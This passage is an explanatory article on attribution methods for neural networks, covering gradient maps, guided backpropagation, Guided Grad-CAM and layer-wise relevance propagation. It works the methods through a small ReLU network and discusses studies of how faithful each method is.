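# Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation: attribution by modified gradients

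## Reading a network's gradient as an explanation, up to 2013

Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explain a single output of a neural network, such as the high score an image classifier gave one photograph for the class "gazelle". Both are attribution methods, which give each input feature (a pixel of an image, a token of a text) a score for its share in the output or its influence on it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a vector, with one entry per feature, that distributes the credit for a prediction. For an image, the vector can be displayed as a heatmap.

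Guided backpropagation and LRP both work back from the output to the input in a single pass, which resembles an ordinary gradient computation with some local rules replaced. Researchers used the gradient as an explanation before either method existed, and seeing how it behaves on a small network makes the later changes easier to follow.

### A small ReLU network and its backward pass

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total, z. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit with positive z is active and outputs z, while a unit with negative z is inactive and outputs zero. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits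 into probabilities.

The following network has two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases:

- z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x1 + x2, z3 = −x1 + x2
- h1, h2, h3 = ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2), ReLU(z3)
- y = 4h1 − h2 + 2h3

For the input x = (2, 1), the sums are z = (1, 3, −1), so h = (1, 3, 0) and y = 4 − 3 + 0 = 1. The output y serves as a logit. Unit 2 is active and lowers y because its weight to y is −1. Unit 3 has a positive weight to y but is inactive, so it adds nothing. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from how they treat units like these two.

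The gradient of y consists of its partial derivatives with respect to x1 and x2. Backpropagation computes them with the chain rule, starting at the output. (Training uses the same algorithm to find how an error depends on the weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and backpropagation continues to the input.) In the backward pass, each hidden unit receives an upstream signal from the layer above, which in this network is just the unit's weight to y. The backward pass multiplies this signal by the derivative of the ReLU, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. At z = 0 the derivative does not exist, and software conventionally uses 0. The ReLU derivatives of a layer therefore form a mask of zeros and ones, which is fixed by the forward pass.

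| Unit | z | h | Upstream signal | ReLU derivative | Signal after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last step multiplies each surviving signal by the weight between the unit and the input, and adds up the results:

- ∂y/∂x1 = 4·1 + (−1)·1 + 0·(−1) = 3
- ∂y/∂x2 = 4·(−1) + (−1)·1 + 0·1 = −5

The gradient at (2, 1) is therefore (3, −5). As a check, increasing x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises y from 1 to 1.3, and increasing x2 from 1 to 1.1 lowers y from 1 to 0.5.

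*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) states that a ReLU network with fixed masks is an affine map, meaning a matrix times the input plus a constant. In the example, the constant is zero and the map is y = 3x1 − 5x2, which holds for every input that leaves units 1 and 2 active and unit 3 inactive.

### The gradient map

Explaining a single decision by a local derivative predates deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a two-class prediction as the gradient of the predicted probability at the input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the size shows by how much. They tested this on a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species, grouped into one class. The explanation vectors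 indicated that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* by a smaller petal area and *Iris virginica* by a larger one, which a ranking of features for the whole dataset would not have shown.

Probabilities have a drawback here, which *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) credits Baehrens and colleagues with having noticed: their gradients shrink when the classifier is very certain. The softmax shows why. If S_c is the logit of class c and P_c its probability, then

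∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k).

As P_c approaches 1, the sum over classes approaches ∇S_c and the bracket goes to zero, so an explanation would be weakest where the prediction is most confident.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit S_c rather than the probability. They justified this choice for a companion technique, which searches for an image with a high class score, because the search could raise a probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. They started from a linear classifier, S_c(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel of the image I matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I0 it can be approximated by its first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the partial derivatives of S_c at I0. The gradient map displays these derivatives as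 an image. Simonyan and colleagues took their absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The computation takes a single backward pass and needs no annotation beyond the class labels used in training.

For the running example, their recipe gives (3, 5). The second input appears brighter, but the map no longer shows that increasing it lowers the output. Whether to drop the sign depends on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that this is because the same object, such as a ball, calls for opposite signs depending on whether it is darker or brighter than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, positive derivatives carry information about the class.

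Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether the maps locate objects. They took the pixels with the top 5 per cent of values as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30 per cent as samples of the background. They then used these samples to run a standard colour-segmentation algorithm and drew a box around the largest connected region. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which counted an image as correct if any of five guesses was right, this procedure had an error of 46.4 per cent. The winning system, trained on annotated boxes, had an error of 29.9 per cent. The gradient map therefore contains information about where the object is, but the error rate measures the map and the segmentation step together, and it is weak evidence about whether any individual bright pixel mattered.

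### Why the maps look noisy

A gradient map of a photograph is a scatter of bright dots, denser around the object but also common on empty background. Smilkov and colleagues listed several possible causes. One is that the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Another is that the derivative fluctuates so quickly with small changes in the input that its value at any single point means little. They supported the second explanation by gradually changing an image's pixel values by a tiny amount in a random direction. The image looked the same to a person and the network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely.

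In the running example, the gradient at (1.01, 0.99) is (3, −5). At (0.99, 1.01), unit 1 has switched off and unit 3 has switched on, so the output follows y = −3x1 + x2 and the gradient is (−3, 1). Both signs have flipped, although y has only changed from −1.92 to −1.96. The two points lie in different linear regions, and a deep network has a vast number of borders between such regions.

The rate at which this worsens with depth is known for networks with random weights. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input and 200 ReLU units per layer and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The curve resembled a random walk with one hidden layer and white noise with 24. They proved that, for typical pairs of inputs, the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L with the number of layers L, to about a thousandth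 after ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay considerably when combined with suitable rescaling. Because the analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, we can't use it to determine how much of the noise in a trained classifier's map has this origin.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, disputed the claim that the noise is faithful. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels. The patch cannot help with classification, and test accuracy barely changed, yet the gradient maps were clearly nonzero on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps can be untruthful, because irrelevant features also push units above zero and so let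 the gradient through. "Untruthful" seems too strong, since the derivative is correct and the network's output does change slightly when a patch pixel changes. The experiment refutes the reading of the map in which every bright pixel marks evidence for the class.

Later work attributes more of the noise to the network itself. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU. On three image datasets, with ten random starts each, the gradient maps contained more fine-grained variation the closer the activation function came to the original, sharp-cornered ReLU. They read the noise as a sign that the network relies on fine detail in its input. But *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the gradient operator is a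 high-pass filter, so taking a derivative also exaggerates fine detail. A ripple a·sin(ωx) changes a function by at most a but its slope by as much as aω, so a ripple too small to affect any decision can still dominate the map if its frequency ω is high enough. The two findings are compatible, but they don't settle which effect produced any given dot, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

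### Sensitivity and decomposition

Even a perfectly clean gradient map would show only sensitivity, which is how the output changes under small changes of the input. A person who asks why the score is high may instead want a decomposition, which divides the score among the inputs. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector, where sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less a car and decomposition concerns what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a clearer example, a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to uncover more of the bird would probably raise the rooster score, so sensitivity is high there, but nobody would call the flowers evidence of a rooster. Montavon, Samek and Müller helped to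 develop LRP, a decomposition method, which may have influenced their preference for decomposition. Sensitivity is still what someone needs to find out which small edit would overturn a decision.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) note in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that, for a linear classifier, sensitivity gives feature i the score |w_i| or w_i² whatever the feature's value, while the natural decomposition gives it x_i·w_i, the term it adds to the sum. The equivalent for a network is gradient × input, which multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its input feature. In the running example, this gives (2·3, 1·(−5)) = (6, −5). In magnitude, x1 has the larger contribution even though x2 has the larger derivative.

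The two contributions add up to y = 1 because this is a ReLU network without biases. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every z by t and leaves every mask unchanged, so f(tx) = t·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x). An attribution has the property of completeness if its entries sum to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value at some baseline input.

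When a network has biases, gradient × input no longer has to sum to the output. Suppose unit 1 had a bias of 2. Then z1 would be 3 and y would be 9, but the gradient would still be (3, −5) and gradient × input would still sum to 1. The missing 8 is the bias times the derivative of y with respect to it, 2·4. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output always equals the sum of gradient × input plus the sum of each bias times the output's derivative with respect to it. They add that in practical networks the implicit biases, such as those from normalisation layers, are often much larger than the explicit ones, so gradient × input can leave out a large part of the score. It can even leave out the whole score, as in an example that Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) use in *Robust Explainability*. The function f(x) = 1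 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 for every x above 1, so its gradient there is zero and so is gradient × input, although the output would fall to 0 if x did. This is usually called saturation.

Completeness also does not guarantee that each individual contribution is accurate. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. For x2 in the running example the estimate is exact, since the output at (2, 0) is 6, a rise of 5, which matches x2's contribution of −5. For x1 it is wrong. Removing a contribution of 6 should lower y from 1 to −5, but the output at (0, 1) is still 1. As x1 falls to 0, unit 1 switches off and unit 3 switches on, and the gradient at (2, 1) does not include unit 3. Smilkov and colleagues point out another problem, which affects images. Where black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white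 background always gets zero attribution, however much the classification depends on it, and some of the sharpness in the finished map may come from edges copied from the photograph.

One might therefore want to change the backward pass itself. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), discards some of the signals to obtain a cleaner picture, while LRP divides the output among the inputs by a different rule. In general, the result is no longer the derivative of the network's output, so the small-change check that confirmed (3, −5) no longer applies and the new map needs some other justification.

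## Guided backpropagation: discarding negative gradients, 2013–2014

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus intended the deconvnet to show what a unit in the middle of an image classifier responds to, not to explain the classifier's decision. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image, and the outputs of one filter at all positions form a feature map. First-layer filters work directly on pixels, so their weights can be viewed as small pictures. Filters in higher layers work on other feature maps, so their weights are hard to interpret by eye. The deconvnet projects a single activation from such a layer back to the pixels.

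### The deconvnet

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass on one image. Zeiler and Fergus then set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and send the result down through the network. Each layer on the way takes up to three steps:

1. Unpooling. In the forward pass, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a feature map. The deconvnet records where each maximum was, in variables called switches, and on the way down it puts the signal back at that place.
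2. Rectification. The deconvnet applies a ReLU to the signal itself, which sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering. The transposed filters carry the signal back to the layer below through the same weights that the forward pass used.

Backpropagation unpools and filters in the same way as the deconvnet, because the derivative of max pooling is 1 at the location of the maximum and 0 elsewhere, and the derivative of a convolution is its transposed filter. The two procedures therefore differ mainly at the ReLU, where backpropagation zeroes the signal if the unit was inactive and the deconvnet zeroes it if the signal itself is negative. Zeiler and Fergus justified their rule without appealing to derivatives. They argued that because a ReLU never outputs a negative value, a valid reconstruction of a layer should not contain one either.

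For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus displayed the projections of its nine strongest activations beside the matching image patches. For one fifth-layer map, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections picked out the grass in the background. The projections also revealed aliasing artefacts in the second layer of an earlier ImageNet network. They traced the artefacts to first-layer filters that moved four pixels at a time. A version with smaller filters and a step of two pixels classified images better.

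Zeiler and Fergus also compared some projections with an occlusion test, in which they slid a grey square across the image and recorded how the network responded. A feature map's activity dropped strongly when the square covered the structure visible in its projection. But a picture of a feature does not necessarily explain the class score. In one of their three examples, a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

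### Three rules for a ReLU

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) encountered a limit of the deconvnet because their network had no max pooling. The network instead reduces resolution with convolutions that move two pixels at a time. The ImageNet version had 12 convolutional layers and a top-1 error of 41.2 per cent, close to the 40.7 per cent of a well-known network with six times as many parameters.

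The shape of a deconvnet picture depends on the input image only through the pooling switches, which a network without pooling lacks. The running example has no pooling, and its upstream signals are the fixed weights 4, −1 and 2, so the deconvnet gives the same map for every input. Springenberg and colleagues used this property to display what the first three layers of such a network had learned without reference to any image. In higher layers, the method produced no recognisable structure. They explained that a high-level unit responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent them all.

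Their remedy was to bring back the mask of active units while keeping the deconvnet's test on the signal. Let z be the input to a ReLU, let g be the upstream signal, and let a square bracket equal 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The three rules then send the following signals down:

- Backpropagation: [z > 0] · g
- Deconvnet: [g > 0] · g
- Guided backpropagation: [z > 0] · [g > 0] · g

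At the input (2, 1), the running example gives:

| Unit | z | Upstream signal g | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying by the first-layer weights and adding up gives the maps:

- Backpropagation: (3, −5), as before
- Deconvnet: (4 − 2, −4 + 2) = (2, −2)
- Guided backpropagation: (4, −4)

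The deconvnet includes the inactive unit 3. Guided backpropagation leaves it out, and also leaves out unit 2.

Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative gradients because these belong to units that decrease the activation they wanted to visualise. This extra mask adds a "guidance signal" from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation. They acknowledged that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, and called the result an imputed gradient.

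To compare the methods, they replaced the two-pixel steps of the trained network with max pooling, which gave them switches. They then visualised strong activations in the last convolutional layer and the layer just before the softmax. Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Because adding the pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures.

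All of this evidence was visual. Springenberg and colleagues did not measure any property of the maps or test whether changing the highlighted pixels changed the activation. The pictures support their claim, which was about visualisation, but a sharp picture can still give a wrong impression of what the activation depends on. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) also judged by eye in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they compared methods on two photographs and found guided backpropagation the sharpest.

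### What the rule removes

Unit 2 is active and lowers the output by 3, but guided backpropagation discards its signal because it is negative, regardless of its size. If the unit's weight to y were −100 instead of −1, the output would be 4 − 300 = −296 and the gradient would be (−96, −104), so increasing either input would lower y. The guided map would still be (4, −4).

In the altered network, x1 has the highest guided value, but increasing it lowers the output. This contradicts a common reading of guided maps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which presents the attribution toolkit Zennit, describes a guided map as highlighting the features that would most raise the output if increased. Even in the original network, the guided value of 4 overstates the effect of x1, whose derivative is 3.

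A guided map can also contain negative values, such as the −4 for x2, although people often describe the method as keeping only positive gradients. The rule acts at the ReLUs, and the signal then passes through the first layer's weights. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, attaches its modification to each ReLU module and returns whatever arrives at the input without rectifying it. Taking absolute values of the result, as with many gradient maps, gives x1 and x2 equal brightness, although unit 1 rises with x1 and falls with x2.

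Multiplying the guided map by the input does not restore completeness. The product is (8, −4), which sums to 4, while the output is 1. In this small network, the sum includes unit 1's contribution of 4 but omits unit 2's contribution of −3. In a deep network, guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU layer, and the difference no longer corresponds to a list of omitted output terms.

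Guided backpropagation is not linear in the output it explains, either. The gradient of −y is (−3, 5), the negative of the gradient of y. Under guided backpropagation, reversing the sign of the output makes the upstream signals −4, 1 and −2. Only unit 2 is now both active and receiving a positive signal, so the map is (1, 1) rather than (−4, 4), the negative of the map for y. Only units that receive a negative signal when y is explained can contribute to the map for −y.

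This matters when someone explains why a classifier preferred one class to another by attributing the difference between their logits. If the logits are A = 4h1 + 2h3 and B = h2, the guided map is (4, −4) for A and (1, 1) for B. For y = A − B, the map is again (4, −4), so class B has no effect on it. Subtracting the two separate maps would give the correct gradient, (3, −5), but only because the network has a single hidden layer. With more layers, each backward pass discards further signals lower down, and the difference between the maps is generally not the gradient.

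### Positive signals and positive paths

One can write a gradient as a sum over all paths from the input to the output, where each path through active units contributes the product of its weights. Two negative weights on a path make a positive product. For instance, if a pixel lowers the activity of a unit that itself lowers the class score, the path through that unit adds a positive term to the pixel's gradient. Guided backpropagation stops the backward signal at that unit.

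Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, defend discarding negative gradients. They argue that a pixel that raises the output by suppressing a feature is evidence that the feature is absent, and they consider such evidence less worth displaying because an image lacks far more features than it contains. They applied a variant of guided backpropagation to a network that predicts a photograph's correct orientation. The maps suggested that the network relied on the outlines of light fixtures, and that it misjudged one photograph because it mistook a wine glass for a light fixture. Joshi and Guerzhoy call these interpretations speculative. Their defence suits viewers who want to see which visible object the network used, but it fits poorly when two classes differ mainly because one lacks a feature.

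They also state that a pixel is prominent only if some path connects it to the output through active units and positive derivatives alone. This is correct for positive entries in the map, because a sum can be positive only if at least one of its terms is. But the rule tests the total signal at each ReLU, not each path separately, and a positive total may include negative terms. Suppose a unit feeds two units in the next layer through weights of 1 and −1, and signals of 5 and 2 come back from them. The total is 5 − 2 = 3, so the rule lets it through, with the negative path still counted. If the signals were 5 and 6, the total would be −1, and the rule would discard everything, including the positive path's contribution.

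A path of positive weights therefore does not guarantee that a signal gets through, and a negative weight does not by itself block one. This also holds for the last step to the pixels, where no test follows. A pixel can depress one feature and still have a positive total because it activates another more strongly, so Joshi and Guerzhoy's further claim that displayed pixels never depress a feature is too strong.

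### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation maps do not distinguish well between classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the maps of the two classes are nearly identical. In the same paper, *Grad-CAM*, they combine guided backpropagation with the coarser method of that name, which locates the region relevant to a class. Later work links the poor class distinction to guided backpropagation's tendency to recover the image itself.

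Grad-CAM stops its backward pass at a late convolutional layer, usually the last. Let A^k be the k-th feature map there and S_c the logit of class c. The method averages the derivative of S_c with respect to A^k over all positions, which gives the feature map a single weight α_k. The heatmap is then

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

For the networks in the original experiments, the heatmap is only 14 by 14 cells. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided map pixel by pixel. Where the heatmap is zero, the product is zero, so the dog disappears from the explanation of "cat". The fine detail in the remaining region still comes from guided backpropagation, so it has the same omissions. Selvaraju and colleagues got similar results with the deconvnet, but chose guided backpropagation because its maps had fewer artefacts and were generally less noisy.

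To test Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for 90 pairs of an image and a category, using photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and asked 43 online workers which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33 per cent with the deconvnet and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the workers seem to have learned nothing useful about the class from the guided backpropagation maps. The workers did better with the deconvnet, although Selvaraju and colleagues found its pictures less attractive, which undercuts the use of visual quality to rank the methods.

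In another study, 54 workers saw maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they favoured the more accurate network by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided maps therefore differ between networks in ways that help people judge which is more accurate. Sharpness may partly explain this, since Grün and colleagues had noticed, on two photographs and four networks, that guided maps were more sharply focused for networks with lower error.

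Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion maps, which measure how the class score changes when a patch covers part of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. All three values are low. Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map makes the picture much more detailed but raises the correlation by only 0.007.

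In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) studied a network that answers questions about images. They compared its guided backpropagation and occlusion maps with the regions that people chose to view when answering the same questions. The rank correlation with the human choices was 0.292 for guided backpropagation and 0.173 for occlusion, against 0.623 between one person and another. But occlusion directly measures how the network's output changes when a region is hidden. The higher score for guided backpropagation may just mean that its maps emphasise objects that people also look at.

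Guided Grad-CAM remains in use, particularly in medicine. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) trained networks to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart from a 12-lead electrocardiogram. They used 8,842 recordings simulated from a model of one person's heart, with 24 possible regions for the pathway. The network they chose to explain correctly classified 95.03 per cent of test cases. It treats the recording as an image with one column per lead, so the Grad-CAM heatmap had the same dimensions as the guided backpropagation map and they could multiply the two.

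Ragonesi and colleagues took the absolute values of the product and calculated each lead's share of the total. Lead V2 had the largest share, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. This matches an earlier finding that the position of the pathway alters the signal most in V2. The agreement is encouraging but is not independent confirmation, because the earlier finding comes from the study that produced the simulated recordings. The ranking also cannot separate leads that support a location from leads that count against it, because the guided pass discards many negative gradients and taking absolute values removes the remaining signs.

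### Networks without ReLUs

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, so it returns the ordinary gradient in a network that has none. This can also happen in a single branch of a network. The question-answering network that Goyal and colleagues examined had ReLUs in its image branch but none in its question branch. They point out that the scores for words were therefore true gradients, while the scores for pixels were guided ones, so comparing word scores with pixel scores would have meant comparing different quantities.

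Two programs that compute the same outputs can produce different maps in Captum, depending on how their code calls ReLU. Captum finds ReLUs by looking for PyTorch's ReLU module and, according to its documentation, does not properly override a ReLU called as a plain function.

The problem lies in the method as well as the software, as unit 2 of the running example shows. If the inputs are never negative, as with raw pixel values, then z2 = x1 + x2 is never negative, and removing the unit's ReLU changes no output. But without that ReLU, nothing blocks the unit's signal of −1, and the guided map at (2, 1) changes from (4, −4) to (3, −5), which is the gradient. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on where a network's designer placed ReLUs as well as on the function the network computes.

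This has become more relevant as designers have moved to other activation functions. The standard vision transformer, an image network built on the architecture of language models, uses a smooth function called GELU, which can output small negative values. Researchers still apply guided backpropagation to these networks. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes* (2026) adapts it to three-dimensional brain scans of people with Parkinson's disease, and describes the rule as keeping excitatory contributions and disregarding inhibitory ones at the ReLUs. In a transformer that has only GELUs, an implementation like Captum's would filter out nothing and produce a plain gradient map.

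## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its rules, from 2015

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the input pixels, rather than starting from a gradient as guided backpropagation does. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The amount being divided is called relevance. Starting with the output unit, each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, and the shares that reach the pixels form the map.

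Bach and colleagues interpret positive relevance on a pixel as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. This interpretation needs a neutral point, so they assume that the classifier's output is positive when it detects the class, negative when it does not, and zero when it is maximally uncertain. The logits of a softmax classifier have no such neutral point. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds 10 to the total relevance that LRP distributes from the logit being explained.

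### Conservation and the basic rule

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints rather than a single formula. Each unit sends a message to every unit that feeds it. A unit's relevance must equal the sum of the messages it receives from above, and the messages it sends must add up to that relevance. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, a property called conservation. Conservation gives completeness, meaning that the pixel scores add up to the output.

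Many maps satisfy these constraints, including misleading ones. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input to a linear classifier receives relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. In the last layer of the running example, where unit 1 contributes 4 and unit 2 contributes −3, the units would receive 4/7 and 3/7 of the output. These shares add up to the output, but unit 2 appears to support an output that it lowers.

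The basic rule keeps the signs. Let a_i be the value of unit i in the lower layer, w_ij its weight to unit j in the layer above, and z_ij = a_i·w_ij its contribution to unit j. With a bias b_j, the sum at unit j is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j. The rule, now usually called LRP-0, is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

For the running example at x = (2, 1), where y = 1, it works as follows:

- The output has relevance 1. It received 4 from unit 1, −3 from unit 2 and 0 from unit 3, so the hidden relevances are 4, −3 and 0.
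- Unit 1 received 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, which sum to 1. Its relevance of 4 becomes 8 for x1 and −4 for x2.
- Unit 2 received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, which sum to 3. Its relevance of −3 becomes −2 for x1 and −1 for x2.
- The totals are 8 − 2 = 6 for x1 and −4 − 1 = −5 for x2.

The relevance sums to 1 in every layer. Gradient × input also gave the map (6, −5), and the two methods agree on every ReLU network.

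The rule does not use the derivative of the activation function, so it also applies to activation functions with kinks or jumps. Bach and colleagues point out that, once a unit's relevance is fixed, its activation function has no further effect on how that relevance is shared. Removing the ReLU from unit 2 changed the guided map from (4, −4) to (3, −5), but it leaves the LRP-0 map at (6, −5) because all the forward values stay the same. Max pooling is a limiting case in which the largest value in a neighbourhood receives all the relevance.

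The original evidence for the maps was largely visual. In one test, Bach and colleagues trained an older type of classifier, which counts small visual patterns, to distinguish image tiles that contained a polygon from tiles with only circles or no shapes. On a test picture, the heatmap was positive near polygons and weakly negative near circles, although the training labels did not include the shapes' positions. This supports the map's positive and negative signs in a case where the right answer is fairly clear. It does not test the neural-network rules, since the classifier was not a neural network and the top step of the decomposition used a Taylor expansion.

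### How biases and ε absorb relevance

LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly only when the units have no biases. A unit with a bias passes on R_j·(1 − b_j/z_j), and the rest stays with the bias. Suppose again that unit 1 has a bias of 2, so that z1 = 3 and y = 9. Unit 1 then has a relevance of 12. It sends 8 to x1 and −4 to x2, a total of 4, and the other 8 stays with the bias. The input map is still (6, −5), which sums to 1 instead of the output, 9.

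Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. Splitting the 8 equally would give (10, −1), which sums to 9. This restores conservation, but neither input helped produce the extra relevance. Without this redistribution, an active unit with a negative bias passes down more relevance than it received.

A second difficulty is the division by z_j. If a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the ratios z_ij/z_j become very large. At the input (1.01, 0.99), unit 1 receives 1.01 and −0.99, which sum to 0.02, so the ratios are 50.5 and −49.5. When LRP-0 runs through a whole ReLU network, these large ratios do no harm, because the unit's relevance shrinks along with z_j. They can cause problems when the relevance comes from another rule. If a different rule in the layer above had assigned the whole output, −1.92, to unit 1, LRP-0 would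 turn it into −96.96 for x1 and 95.04 for x2.

LRP-ε limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j,

where sign(0) counts as 1. A unit without a bias passes on the fraction |z_j|/(|z_j| + ε) of its relevance, and the stabiliser ε absorbs the rest. Units with small sums lose the most, which weakens the influence of faint and noisy signals on the map. If ε is very large, almost nothing reaches the input.

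With ε = 0.1 at every layer, the running example gives (4.85, −4.19), which sums to 0.67. With ε = 1, the output passes 2 to unit 1 and −1.5 to unit 2. Unit 1 passes on half of its relevance, and unit 2, whose sum is larger, passes on three quarters. The map is (1.25, −1.375), which sums to −0.125. This total is negative even though the output is positive, because the stabiliser has absorbed much more of the positive relevance than of the negative. These values of ε are large for such small numbers, but they show that ε changes the balance of a map as well as its size.

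### Separating positive and negative contributions

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that shares relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. Let z_j⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to unit j, including a positive bias, and z_j⁻ the sum of the negative ones. LRP-αβ is

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺/z_j⁺ + β · z_ij⁻/z_j⁻) · R_j, with α + β = 1.

The terms within each denominator don't cancel, so the ratios lie between 0 and 1. The two parameters set the weights of supporting and opposing contributions in the map.

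Opposing contributions get the opposite sign only if β is negative. With α = β = 1/2, which Bach and colleagues use to illustrate conservation, units 1 and 2 in the running example would receive 0.5 each, although unit 2 lowers the output. Later papers usually write the second term with a minus sign, so the common setting LRP-α2β1 means α = 2 and β = −1 in the formula above.

The output has contributions of both signs, so LRP-α2β1 assigns relevance 2 to unit 1 and −1 to unit 2, which sum to 1. Unit 1 also has contributions of both signs and passes 4 to x1 and −2 to x2. Unit 2 has only positive contributions, 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so its negative term is 0/0. If the software sets this term to zero, the positive term passes on twice the unit's relevance, −4/3 to x1 and −2/3 to x2. The resulting map is (8/3, −8/3), which sums to 0 instead of 1.

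LRP-αβ therefore conserves relevance only if every unit with relevance has contributions of both signs, or if β = 0. An implementation could fix this case by using α = 1 for unit 2, which would give (10/3, −7/3). Units in large networks typically have hundreds of inputs and weights of both signs, so the failure should be rarer there.

LRP-α2β1 has another drawback in deep networks. A unit with a relevance of 1 sends out 2 and −1, so the total is still 1 but the absolute values add up to 3. The positive and negative amounts can each grow this way from layer to layer. This may help explain why Montavon and colleagues found that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, while LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

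LRP-α1β0 is the z+ rule, which shares relevance only among positive contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺) · R_j.

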